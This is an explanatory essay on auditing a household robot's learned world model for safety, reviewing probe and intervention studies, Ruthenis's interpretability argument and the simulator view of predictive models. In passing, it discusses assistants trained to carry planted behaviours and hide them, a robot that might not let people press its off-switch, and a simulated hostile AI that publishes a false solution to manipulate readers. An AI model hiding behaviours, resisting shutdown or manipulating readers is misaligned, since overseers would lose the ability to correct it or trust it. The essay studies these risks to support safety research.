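An audit of the base model behind the 56 assistants would not have found the planted behaviors, because they were added later. Base models as a rule have no such behaviors to find, but the invented documents are a partial exception. They contained no demonstrations, only reports about a fictional assistant. The model learned to predict these reports, then behaved as they described when told that it was that assistant. Similar reports could also appear in pretraining data, where an auditor could look for them before any assistant existed.

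### The case in four premises

The argument for auditing the robot's world model at the pause has four premises:

1. Nothing in the system yet gains from misleading the auditor.
2. The world model has already learned the concepts that matter for safety.
3. Those concepts remain in place when developers attach goals.
4. Knowing the concepts is enough to set the agent's goals, or to check them.

The first two are enough to audit knowledge, but any conclusion about the finished robot also requires the other two.

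The first premise is the best supported, because no reward has yet shaped the world model. The test assistants' behaviour is consistent with this, since they concealed it reliably only after the researchers had trained them to. The main reservation is that a predictor might develop aims of its own, as discussed above. Even a network with no motive to mislead can also be unreadable.

The second premise depends on the data, and efforts to make the data safe can undermine that premise. If the developers remove every video in which someone gets hurt, the robot will know less about how to injure people, but it will also be worse at predicting that a pan handle sticking out over the stove may lead to a burn. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered language models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can refuse a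 question once it recognises the subject, while the robot has to predict a burn in order to prevent it.

Whether concepts survive later training is a question for evidence about agents that keep learning. The fourth premise is where people disagree most.

### The argument that reading the world model is enough

Thane Ruthenis made the boldest case for the fourth premise in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). He imagined tools that let people read and edit everything in the world model of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) while its plans and values stayed completely opaque. He argued that such tools would be enough to align the AGI, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its designers want.

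His main reason is what alignment researchers call the pointers problem. People care about abstract things, such as whether a guest is safe, but rewards are much easier to write in terms of sensor readings. If the household robot earns reward whenever its camera sees no dirty plates, it can earn that reward by pushing the plates under the sofa. With a readable world model, the developers could find the variable that represents whether the plates are dirty, wherever they are, and define the reward on that.

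Ruthenis saw several ways to proceed. Developers could fine-tune the existing system towards the right concept, or keep only the world model and train a new policy on it, aimed at the chosen concept. The second option would also discard any unwanted values the old system had formed. With a better theory of intelligence, they might write the planner by hand. If all of this failed, they could study the world model for useful discoveries, although it would gain no further knowledge without an agent to extend it.

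The goal could be corrigibility, roughly the disposition to accept correction, which Ruthenis thought might be a simpler concept to find than a complete account of human values. Another candidate was doing what a person means by a request. If the developers understood how to translate between the machine's concepts and their own, they could build that translation into how the machine interprets orders.

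All of this assumes that the concepts are there in a form people can recognise. Ruthenis relied here on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the useful high-level concepts are largely a feature of the world, so that different learners will tend to arrive at the same ones. His later plan, *Research Agenda*, contains a more exact version. The low-level parts of a system, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, become independent of one another once the high-level state $\Lambda$ is given:

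$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \Lambda).$$

The high-level state is also the information that all the parts share. In a pot of well-stirred soup, for example, any spoonful reveals the temperature of the pot, and for someone who already knows that temperature, one spoonful gives almost no further information about the next. A cook and a robot will therefore both predict the next spoonful best by tracking the temperature, whatever their goals. If "person", "asleep" and "locked" work like temperature, a world model trained by prediction should contain them too.

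He also argued that the concepts in an agent's world model must share a stable format, because the planner and the parts that hold the agent's values all need to be able to use any of those concepts. Someone who worked out the format could then read the whole model at once instead of decoding it feature by feature.

This second argument is weaker for the household robot than for the AGI Ruthenis had in mind, which already had a planner and values. At the pause, the robot has neither, so nothing has yet forced its concepts into a common format. Ruthenis also points out that a world model connects the senses to the rest of the agent, which still gives some reason to expect the model to be orderly from the beginning. An auditor may therefore have to choose between auditing the world model before it has been used to pursue any goal and waiting until such use has made it easier to read.

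Ruthenis also conceded that existing networks looked less tidy than his argument required. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as being in Rome, but did not mention it when the subject was Rome. Ruthenis thought that people had not yet learned to see the unified model, or that it would form only in more capable systems. An auditor may therefore have to test several copies of the same concept. The robot might recognise pills on a bathroom shelf with one part of its network and pills on a kitchen table with another, and an auditor who had tested only the first would overstate what the test had established.

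*Research Agenda* proposes building a readable world model instead of decoding an unreadable one. A description is shorter if it states information shared by many parts of the data only once, so a search for the shortest description should discover high-level concepts. If length is measured in a language people can read, such as Python, any unfamiliar notation has to be defined in steps that start from Python. People could then follow those definitions one at a time.

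Ruthenis lists this plan as his current work, but it is far from a working system. When he published it, he had a well-developed theory for only one of its three parts, learning an abstraction from suitable examples. He had only preliminary ideas for another part, sorting raw data into such examples automatically. He also called making the model safe "fairly nontrivial", since a very powerful world model would be the product of strong optimisation even if no agent were built on it.

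### Same concepts, different goals

One commenter on Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* objected that it discussed purposes and reward functions too little. The commenter argued that two agents with the same concepts but very different purposes will behave very differently, so perfectly understanding an agent's concepts would not show that it was aligned. The commenter also suspected Ruthenis of making the familiar mistake of believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be good by nature.

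Ruthenis replied that he had not claimed this. An agent can know exactly what a paperclip is without wanting to make paperclips. He planned to train a world model that happens to contain the concepts people care about, read it, and then build a different agent on top of it, with goals that refer to those concepts.

This answers the accusation, but it also settles what an audit of the world model can establish. On Ruthenis's own account, the concepts don't determine the goals, which developers have to choose and install afterwards. The audit gives developers concepts they can use to specify those goals, but all the evidence that the robot will behave well has to come from the later step.

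Other commenters doubted that the materials would be good enough for that step. One pointed out that the same world can be divided up in many ways. People can be grouped by job or by nationality, and neither grouping can be recovered from the other. Depending on its training, a world model may contain several rough matches for a human concept and leave out other divisions. Ruthenis agreed that a system would learn only the abstractions it had a use for. He accepted that "human values" might be too muddled to find, but expected targets such as corrigibility to be more definite. If they were not, he thought, the natural abstraction hypothesis would have failed.

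Another commenter was confident that world models would contain readable concepts of chairs and similar objects, but pessimistic about values. Many promising methods could learn what a chair is, but the best known way to learn values, inferring them from people's behaviour, leaves too many possibilities open. A third noted that even a fairly strong form of the hypothesis covers only concepts that correspond to a natural abstraction, that the machine has learned faithfully, and that people can understand. The concepts of trees and dogs probably meet all three conditions.

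One commenter observed that even tiny language networks contain a clear signal of whether a text expresses pleasure or displeasure, which is a rough measure of how well things match what the writer wants. Text provides this signal because people constantly write down what they like and dislike. But a kitchen camera records much less of this. It may catch a smile or a slammed door, but nobody on the video explains that they wanted the robot to ask before throwing away the newspaper.

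Most of the concepts the kitchen robot needs are more like "chair" than like the concepts of moral philosophy, which helps, but a concept can pass an audit and still make a poor goal. Suppose the auditors find that the world model correctly distinguishes a sleeping person from a heap of blankets in 99.9 percent of imagined scenes. The planner then compares 10,000 ways to carry the laundry across the bedroom, and in about ten of them the model misclassifies the person as blankets. If the shortest route crosses the bed, the planner will rank those ten plans highest, because they are the only ones in which the short route appears harmless. The audit measured the concept's average error rate, but the planner favors plans in which an error hides the harm.

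### What the audit could certify for the household robot

The robot's value function will see the world only through the world model's internal state $z$. This gives one firm connection between what the robot knows and what it can want. If two situations $x$ and $x'$ produce the same internal state, then

$$z(x) = z(x') \;\Rightarrow\; V(z(x)) = V(z(x')) \quad \text{for every value function } V.$$

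A robot whose world model can't distinguish pills from sweets will value them the same, whatever reward the developers choose. An early audit can therefore rule out some good and some bad behaviour, as long as the world model does not change and the value function has no other source of information.

An audit showing that the model can distinguish five outcomes doesn't establish how a later value function will rank them, because all 120 orders remain possible. The following table applies this to four things that matter in a home.

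| | What an early audit could certify | What it could not certify |
|---|---|---|
| People | The model distinguishes a sleeping person from blankets and forecasts that a bump may make someone fall | Whether the robot will go around people or push past them |
| Locks | The model forecasts which movements open a locked cupboard | Whether the robot will leave the cupboard locked when its task would go faster with it open |
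| Medicines | The model distinguishes pills from sweets and forecasts that a child may swallow either | Whether the robot will put the pills out of the child's reach |
| Off-switch | The model forecasts that its arms stop moving when someone presses the switch | Whether the robot will let anyone press it |

The off-switch is the most awkward of the four because the robot's own recordings end when someone presses it. A world model trained on them never has to predict what comes next, so it may have no concept of being off. An audit could test for this by having the model continue a scene in which a hand reaches the switch and checking whether it still predicts normal movement. The developers could fill the gap with recordings from a separate camera that show the robot standing still after it is switched off.

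It is less clear whether developers should fill this gap. A robot that doesn't understand the switch can't plan to protect it, but its developers also can't give it the goal of leaving the switch alone. Ignorance would also be a fragile safeguard. The filtered language models used a dangerous fact as soon as someone put it in the prompt, and a robot working in a kitchen will see people use its switch.

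To check whether the world model lacks knowledge of locks and medicines, the auditors could use the relearning test. They would fine-tune a copy of the model on a few hours of video in which people open locked cupboards, and measure how fast its forecasts improve. Slow improvement would suggest that the model lacked the knowledge, while fast improvement would suggest that it had knowledge the first exam didn't detect.

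Once the developers attach a value function, they can use the results of the early audit to test it. The audit has shown them which internal states represent a pressed switch, a locked cupboard or a child holding a pill box, so they can feed those states to the value function and see how it scores them.

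## How well learned world models can be read today

Auditors have to find the internal state that represents a pressed switch before they can test the robot's value function on it. Researchers have searched for such states in a small number of existing world models, most of them used to play video games or control simulated bodies. They can usually read an object's position from a model's internal state. They have less evidence that the models use this information as a person would expect, and they haven't identified most of what the models represent.

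### Reading the position of a ball

A probe is the usual tool. The auditor leaves the world model fixed, collects its internal activations $h$ for many scenes in which some fact $y$ is known, and fits a simple formula that recovers the fact:

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect recovery, 0 means no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value means worse than that. A nonlinear probe replaces the formula with a small neural network.

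Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. DIAMOND produces the next frame by diffusion, which means removing noise from an image step by step. The game's memory records where the ball and the paddle are, so Zhang had exact labels for 10,000 frames of each game. These are the $R^2$ values for Breakout, taken from whichever layer did best:

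| | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

A linear probe can't recover the ball's position from raw pixels but recovers it fairly well from both models, so training has made the position easier to read. The paddle scores are less informative because a probe recovers the paddle's position equally well from the pixels. In Pong, which has no bricks to complicate the task, the probe scored at least 0.95 for the ball on both models.

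Most of this information in IRIS comes from the part that encodes the current image. Probes on that part already score 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten layers that predict the future add only 0.02. The choice of probe can also matter. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball and the nonlinear probe scored 0.91, so an auditor with only linear probes would have concluded that the layer no longer encoded the ball.

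### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A network can encode a fact that has no influence on its predictions. To test whether a fact has influence, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and check whether the predictions change as expected. Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along the direction $w$ that the probe had found and measured how much the probabilities of the next tokens changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concluded that the model uses these representations.

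The result is weaker than that. Almost any large enough shift will change a network's predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with shifts in random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed. A better test would move the network's internal representation of the ball to the left and check whether the ball in the predicted frame moves left while the paddle stays where it was.

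Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, ran into a similar difficulty with VideoMAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden patches of video. Alam trained a probe to distinguish physically possible scenes from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at the same layer made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and subtracting it made every video possible. But the arithmetic guarantees this for any network:

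$$w \cdot \left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert.$$

A large enough $\alpha$ must change the probe's classification. Alam also found that shifts at later layers had no effect on the probe, but they could not have, because those layers come after the probe's layer. The experiment did not examine the patches VideoMAE fills in, which would show whether the model uses the distinction.

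The evidence from models of board games is cleaner. *MetaOthello* trained transformers on move transcripts from several variants of Othello. Researchers could alter the internal board for one variant using probes trained on another, almost as effectively as with probes trained on the same variant. These models output moves, so an experimenter who flips a piece on the internal board can check the next move against the rules. A kitchen has no such rulebook, so the auditor has to compare the predictions with what happens in a real or simulated kitchen.

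### A correct present and a wrong consequence

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, designed a three-step audit of whether a world model correctly predicts what an action will change:

1. **Capture.** A probe must be able to read the fact from the model's internal state in real situations that the auditor kept out of the probe's training.
2. **Real effect.** The auditor carries out different actions from the same starting point and encodes the actual outcomes. The probe must be able to read the difference the actions made.
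3. **Propagation.** The model then imagines the outcomes of the same actions. The auditor checks whether the probe finds the same difference in the imagined states.

If the probe fails on real states, its readings of imagined states can't be interpreted, because the fault may lie with the probe.

"Real" here means the outcome in the simulator. The main test used Cheetah, a simulated running animal, and LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from video and actions with no task reward. Vakalis probed for the speed of the animal's torso after five time steps in which its joints received different commands. A separate test used Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge, and probed for the speed of the hinge. PreJEPA, the other world model in the table, learns to predict the output of an image encoder that is already trained. The entries are $R^2$ values:

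| Task and model | Speed, from real states | Effect of the action, from real outcomes | Effect of the action, from imagined outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 checkpoints) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

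On Cheetah, LeWorldModel's forecasts of what an action would do to the speed were much worse than a forecast of no effect. Let $e$ be the list of real speed changes for the various actions, and let the imagined changes $\hat e$ be $g$ times as large overall, with cosine similarity $c$ to the real ones. Measured against a forecast of no effect, the score is then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = 2gc - g^2.$$

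Vakalis found that $c$ was close to 0 and that the imagined effects were 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. For these values, the formula gives scores between −2.9 and −6.8, close to the measured scores.

The model's internal state as a whole still moved in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. Both findings can hold because speed is a small part of what changes. Suppose an action changes the internal state by (10, 1), where the second number represents speed. If the model predicts a change of (10, −2), the cosine similarity is 0.96, but the model predicts that speed falls when it actually rises. Similarly, the household robot's model could correctly represent a glass at the edge of the table and predict nearly everything about the scene after a nudge, but still get the glass's movement wrong.

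Vakalis surveyed 32 systems from 13 families and found that only the five PreJEPA runs met all the original eligibility criteria. Those runs passed the checks on real states, but their imagined effects shrank towards zero. Every model that reached the last step did worse on imagined outcomes than on real ones. This comparison is demanding because any imperfect forecast is less accurate than the outcome itself, but the scores far below zero on Cheetah are failures by any standard.

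Leaving out reward did not cause the trouble. On a coarser measure, LeWorldModel's error in forecasting the animal's motion was 0.38, against 0.84 for TD-MPC2, which was trained on reward for the same task. This is encouraging for goal-free training, though it comes from one task and the two models received different kinds of input. Among five sizes of TD-MPC2, the largest was nearly the best at predicting reward but was the worst at forecasting motion, and its performance on the task collapsed. A world model therefore needs to be tested directly, even when its reward predictions are good.

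An audit's result also depends on which part of the model is probed. DreamerV3 describes each moment with a probability distribution and then draws a random sample from it. Vakalis could read the relevant facts from the distribution at all four checkpoints tested, but not from the sample or the model's recurrent memory. An auditor who probed only the sample would have reported that the information was missing.

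Disagreement among PreJEPA's five runs, a measure of the model's uncertainty, tracked the size of its forecast errors fairly well when the actions came from a policy trained for the task (a rank correlation of 0.68), but not at all when the actions were random (0.03). Auditors therefore could not rely on it to flag bad forecasts for unfamiliar behaviour, where a planner would most need the warning.

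### Positions are easier to read than velocities

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give an exact definition of what an auditor would like to establish. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state of the world that follows state $s$ and action $a$, let $r(s)$ be the model's encoding of $s$, and let $\hat f$ be the model's internal prediction. The model is faithful if

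$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

and if different states always have different encodings. In other words, imagining an action must lead to the same internal state as taking the action and observing the result.

The researchers tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three very simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. None of the models solved a task by modelling it faithfully. The researchers had already shown that a probe alone would not reveal this. In that experiment, they used the true simulator in place of a learned model, gave a planner a perfect encoding of the state, and added noise to the predicted transitions. The planner's performance fell, but probes still scored 1.

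In most conditions, the error in reading positions was 0 to 7 percent of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. For velocities it was 3 to 22 percent. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so a model given only images has to infer velocity from several frames. On the cart task, adding the true velocities to TD-MPC2's images raised the agreement between imagined and observed internal states, ten steps ahead, from 30 to 81 percent. A household robot would need velocity as well as position to predict where a running toddler is heading.

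Missing velocities were only part of the problem. The researchers also gave LeWorldModel the complete state of the cart and pole, but scrambled it with a reversible function, so no information was lost. The planner still solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two. An auditor therefore can't assume that a world model has learned something just because its sensors recorded it.

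DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their imagined futures were poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training these systems on reward permits shortcuts, or that their policy and value networks also carry predictive information. LeWorldModel has neither network, so its planner must rely on the model's forecasts. On the cart task, it scored 151 from images and 757 when it received the state directly. The tasks are simple and deterministic. The researchers present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies a good model, and do not claim that all world models fail in these ways.

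### What researchers have found inside V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, the existing system most like the household robot, is much larger than these models. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of its video encoder. Their test videos came in pairs that differed at a single moment, such as when an object disappeared or a cube turned into a cone. Probes on the early layers were close to chance at identifying the impossible video. Accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output.

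A moving ball's speed could be read from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the same point, one-third of the way through the network. Direction was spread over 40 to 50 separate features rather than stored as one number that other computations could reuse, and the activations that represented it had little overlap with those that distinguished possible from impossible events. Shifting the activations along a single probe direction left the ball's decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target. Shifting them along all the probe directions at one layer reduced the error to less than half a degree. These results give little support to Ruthenis's hope for a single format shared by all concepts, although V-JEPA 2's encoder has no planner that would need one.

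Joseph and colleagues also stopped the network from combining information from neighbouring patches and frames in the layers about a third of the way through. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78 to 62 percent, while accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. The network must therefore use this local processing to represent motion. But the researchers measured every effect with probes on the encoder, and didn't test whether the predictor, which a robot would use to plan, forecasts a different future after such a change.

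The best layer to probe is also uncertain. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found that physical information in V-JEPA 2 was most readable much later in the network. On one benchmark, the score was 16 percent a quarter of the way through the network and 54 percent three quarters of the way through. The two studies used different test videos and measures, so their results don't strictly conflict, but an auditor would have to search all the layers again for each new concept.

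Comparing internal states for similarity is a poor way to judge what they contain. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, hid large parts of video clips from several encoders. The internal states of one encoder, VideoPrism, stayed more than 98 percent similar to those for the full clips, but its accuracy at recognising the action fell to 2.7 percent. V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA 2, had an accuracy of 46.1 percent on the same clips.

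### Circuits and shared tools

The strongest causal result on a model-based agent concerns memory. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, a 2025 workshop paper, identifies small subnetworks that preserve the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16 percent of the original parameters. Editing them changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90 percent of attempts on average, so the evidence comes from behaviour rather than from a probe. However, the agent had already learned a task from reward, and the subnetworks controlled its goal-directed behaviour. A world model that has never had a task may not contain such small subnetworks.

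Most researchers have had to write new software for each world model. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard tools for language models assume a sequence of tokens and cannot represent an action or an imagined future. Their software, WorldModelLens, gives different kinds of world model a common interface. It can rerun a recorded episode with one activation changed and show how the model's predicted future differs, a test that the experiments on IRIS and VideoMAE lacked. So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of still images and takes no actions.

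### Why language models are easier to label

A language model's last step turns its final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same step to earlier layers with a tool called a lens. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, a small trained translator $T_\ell$ converts it into the format of the final layer, and the model's own output matrix $U$ converts the result into probabilities for words:

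$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(U\,T_\ell(h_\ell)\bigr).$$

Some internal states are therefore verbalizable, meaning they can be put into words using the model's own vocabulary. If the word "locked" gets a high probability halfway through the network, the auditor has a first guess at what the activation represents. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) extends this method to several kinds of activation in a model with 70 billion parameters, with 90.5 percent fewer trained lens parameters than an earlier method needed. However, the places where a behaviour was most visible were not necessarily those where intervening had the most effect.

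The same method reveals less when the model's output is an image. DreamerV3 can turn an internal state into a picture, and the picture may show a closed cupboard, but no pixel stands for "locked". V-JEPA 2 doesn't predict pixels, so it can't produce a picture at all. Touch and joint positions are harder still to interpret, because people have few words for things like the pressure pattern on a robot's fingertip just before a cup slips. A sensorimotor model may represent that pattern very well, but an auditor would see only a column of numbers that rise shortly before something breaks.

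### How a concept gets a name, and how it gets the wrong one

Because the model itself supplies no words, the auditors have to bring them. One source is captions. Suppose that the auditors have many clips, each with an internal state $z_i$ and a caption that a separate model has turned into a vector $c_i$. They can fit a matrix $W$ that translates the one into the other:

$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert W z_i - c_i \rVert^2.$$

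They can then enter the phrase "a locked cupboard" and look for scenes whose translated state is close to the phrase's vector. Challagundla and colleagues built software that supports such queries. It also uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

The other source is staged scenes. The auditors film cupboards they know to be locked or unlocked and train a probe on the difference. Staging takes more work, but the auditors decide what varies between the clips.

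Either method can attach the right word to the wrong concept. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of clips captioned "locked" and "unlocked", and a key is visible in 90 percent of the "locked" clips and 10 percent of the "unlocked" ones. A probe that detects only the key will be right 90 percent of the time, including on new clips from the same collection. The auditors could expose the mistake by filming locked and unlocked cupboards equally often with and without a key, because the probe would then be right only half the time. But they would have to suspect the key first, and a real kitchen has many other clues that a probe could detect instead, such as who is standing nearby.

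Captions can also be coarser than the model's concepts. Alrasheed and colleagues used clips in which people only pretend to do something, such as pick up an object, and found that V-JEPA models distinguished these actions better than a model trained to reconstruct pixels. A hurried caption writer might describe both the real and the pretended action as "picks up a cup". A label learned from such captions would cover both actions, even though the world model distinguishes them, and a robot later rewarded for "picking up" might learn to only pretend to pick things up.

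An auditor can also start with the model's own categories and name them afterwards. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) sorted V-JEPA 2's internal states into at most eight groups without using labels. The mix of groups differed only slightly between kinds of action, carrying 0.04 to 0.12 bits of information about the action out of a possible 3. Liu stresses that a group's number has no meaning until someone checks which scenes fall into it. The study used pairs of actions as proxies for physical properties such as grasp angle, so a group that separates two actions might reflect some other difference between them.

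Auditors could attach a language model to describe a world model's internal states, but Liu warns that the descriptions may come from the language model's own knowledge. Given a weak signal that a scene contains a sink and a cup, the language model could write that someone is about to wash the cup, even if the world model has no representation of washing. Auditors could test for this by giving the language model states from the wrong clips and checking whether its descriptions remain just as plausible.

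### Is a separate world model easier to read?

Byrnes is pessimistic about reading large world models. He expects a brain-like AGI to learn an enormous one from scratch, without labels. If such a model had a million features and a person needed five minutes to check a proposed name for each, checking them all would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. People would also have no words for some of the features.

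A separate world model may still be easier to read than a network that mixes knowledge with a policy. In a mixed network, an activation that rises when pills are in view might represent the pills, an intention to reach for them, or the reward expected for putting them away. Before any goal exists, the auditor can rule out the expected reward. The auditor can also check a forecast by carrying out the action and observing the result, whereas no recording shows what a policy should have done. When a planner depends entirely on the world model's forecasts, as with LeWorldModel, the auditor at least knows which forecasts will guide the agent. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may keep some of their knowledge in the policy, where an audit of the world model would miss it.

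These advantages help auditors check a label but do little to help them find one. V-JEPA 2's encoder is separate from any policy, yet it spreads a ball's direction over dozens of features. The household robot's auditors could reasonably stage scenes for a few dozen concepts, such as locks, pills and the off-switch, and test each one by comparing imagined actions with real ones. Byrnes's objection applies most strongly to the rest of the model, including any dangerous concept that nobody thought to stage.

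## Using a world model as a simulator

Developers can run a world model forward and watch what it predicts, even if they can't name most of what it represents. People have used base language models this way for years. The practice led to an argument that a pure predictor is safe to use because it has no aims of its own.

### The rules and the characters

The simulator view, which gained influence among AI safety researchers in 2022, compares a base language model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how any arrangement of matter changes over time, including people with goals, but this doesn't imply that the laws have goals. Similarly, a base model supplies rules for continuing a text, and the prompt determines which character's words come next. If the prompt opens a scene between a swindler and a detective, the model will continue both parts, and it will end the scene or have the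 swindler arrested if that is the most likely continuation.

Pretraining gives this view some support. It scores each prediction against text that already exists, so making later text easier to predict does not improve the network's score. The text also comes from people with incompatible aims, so no single aim would help the network predict them all. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, accept the main claim, that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals. But this claim is about the network, and its output can still do harm, as when someone follows financial advice from a simulated swindler.

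### Choosing the context

To get useful work from a simulator, people condition it, which means that they choose a context $c$ and ask what is likely to follow. Let $y$ be the continuation and let $h$ stand for the hidden circumstances behind the text, such as who wrote it and why. Then

$$P(y \mid c) = \sum_h P(y \mid c, h)\,P(h \mid c), \qquad P(h \mid c) \propto P(c \mid h)\,P(h).$$

A good prompt improves a model's continuation by making it likely that the text comes from a good source. For example, if the prompt is the opening of a medical textbook, the model assigns most of the probability to careful authors.

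The context can contain only things that could have appeared in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues compare the procedure that collected the data to a camera. A user can condition on the camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond actually being there, because a thief may have put a picture in front of the lens. In one trial, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the same title as a technical report from a research group, it wrote that the report contained a full solution. The new context made a confident author more likely, but not necessarily a correct one. GPT-3.5 had been through post-training, so this is only rough evidence about base models.

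The model can also be wrong about where the text in its context came from. It may treat an unusual context as fiction, as a prompt written to test a model, or as its own earlier output, in which case any continuation would be a correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. A request for research from 2050 might therefore produce a present-day author's idea of such research. Labelling all training text with its true date and source would help, as would adding more observations to the context. Hubinger and colleagues expect such problems to be inconvenient rather than catastrophic.

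### When the likeliest author is another AI

They are much more worried about contexts that make an AI the likeliest author. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human masters, and by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. The same change can happen with any kind of work. Suppose that AI systems write 10 percent of documents and people write 90 percent, and that a brilliant research plan appears in one in 20 of the AI documents but only one in 1,000 of the human ones. Given a brilliant plan, the probability of an AI author is

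$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.001} \approx 0.85.$$

A user who asks a world model for better work than people normally produce is also unintentionally asking it to predict what an AI would write, and that AI could have any aims. Suppose the user conditions the model on a complete solution to AI alignment appearing next year. Researchers might have found the solution, or a hostile superintelligence might have published a false one to manipulate its readers. Both are improbable, and the model's prediction depends on their relative probabilities.

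A model can imitate a superintelligence without being one or having seen one in its training data. It only needs to represent the possibility that one exists, and even a crude imitation might contain harmful advice. Hubinger and colleagues point out that predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AI systems are unlikely to exist but dangerous if they are likely, so the method fails in the cases where people need it most. They propose conditioning the model on a world without advanced AI, where people do the work. That has probably become harder since 2023, because some base models now also learn from synthetic text and records of AI agents.

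### From "simulator" to "safe"

Some people drew a stronger conclusion from the simulator view. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning is what makes a language model dangerous, developers could build superhuman assistants by lightly fine-tuning a base model, and these would stay close to a harmless simulator.

A former supporter of this inference now rejects it because it leaves out what a superhuman assistant would have to be able to do. Original research runs into unforeseen obstacles. A system can get past them only by choosing its steps based on where it expects them to lead, which already amounts to pursuing a goal. Today's models may do little of this planning, which would explain why they seem safe. A model that could do original research would have to do much more of it, whether its developers trained it by prediction or by reward.

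Some reply that a system can pursue whatever goal the context supplies without having a fixed goal. The critic thinks such a system would be unstable, because long research projects would push it to make its goals consistent. Similarly, a person who abandons their work whenever they see ice cream is bad at long projects and will try to break the habit. Others answer that people may not need superhuman research, because a very large amount of human-level work, checked by people, might be enough. Neither side has an experiment that settles this.

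Another criticism is that good prediction can require more than simulating the author. Suppose a document lists scrambled passwords, each followed by the original. The author made the list by scrambling the passwords, which is easy. The model sees the scrambled version first, so to predict the original perfectly it would have to undo the scrambling, which the author never did. If the scrambling is strong, a real network will fail and guess something that looks like a password. But when the reverse problem is solvable, training on prediction can produce abilities that none of the people who wrote the training data had.

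These criticisms apply most strongly to using a predictor to produce finished plans. They apply less to a model that only forecasts the results of actions somebody else proposes, because the choice between actions happens outside the model.

### The same request to two kinds of model

A sensorimotor world model is a simulator of that second kind. It gives probabilities for what the sensors will record over the next $H$ steps if the motors receive a particular series of commands:

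$$P(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+H} \mid o_{\le t},\, a_{<t},\, a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}).$$

A world model predicts what happens if the arms take a given action, whereas people usually ask a language model something closer to "what would a careful expert say?"

A carer who wants to move a frail man from his bed to a chair can give a base language model the heading of a therapist's handover note. The steps in a likely continuation are to put the chair close to the bed on his stronger side, lock its wheels, let him sit up for a minute in case he is dizzy, and tell him before each movement. The steps come in a sensible order, and the carer can read and question them. However, they reflect what therapists usually write and don't show whether this man's left knee will hold today.

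The household robot's world model can't take the request because its only inputs are recent sensor readings and a list of motor commands. A person, a policy or a planner has to supply that list. If the robot has 14 joints and each receives 50 commands a second, a one-minute transfer needs a list of 42,000 numbers. Given two such lists, the model might forecast that the man's knee buckles only at the faster lifting speed, but it can't suggest asking him whether he wants to get up.

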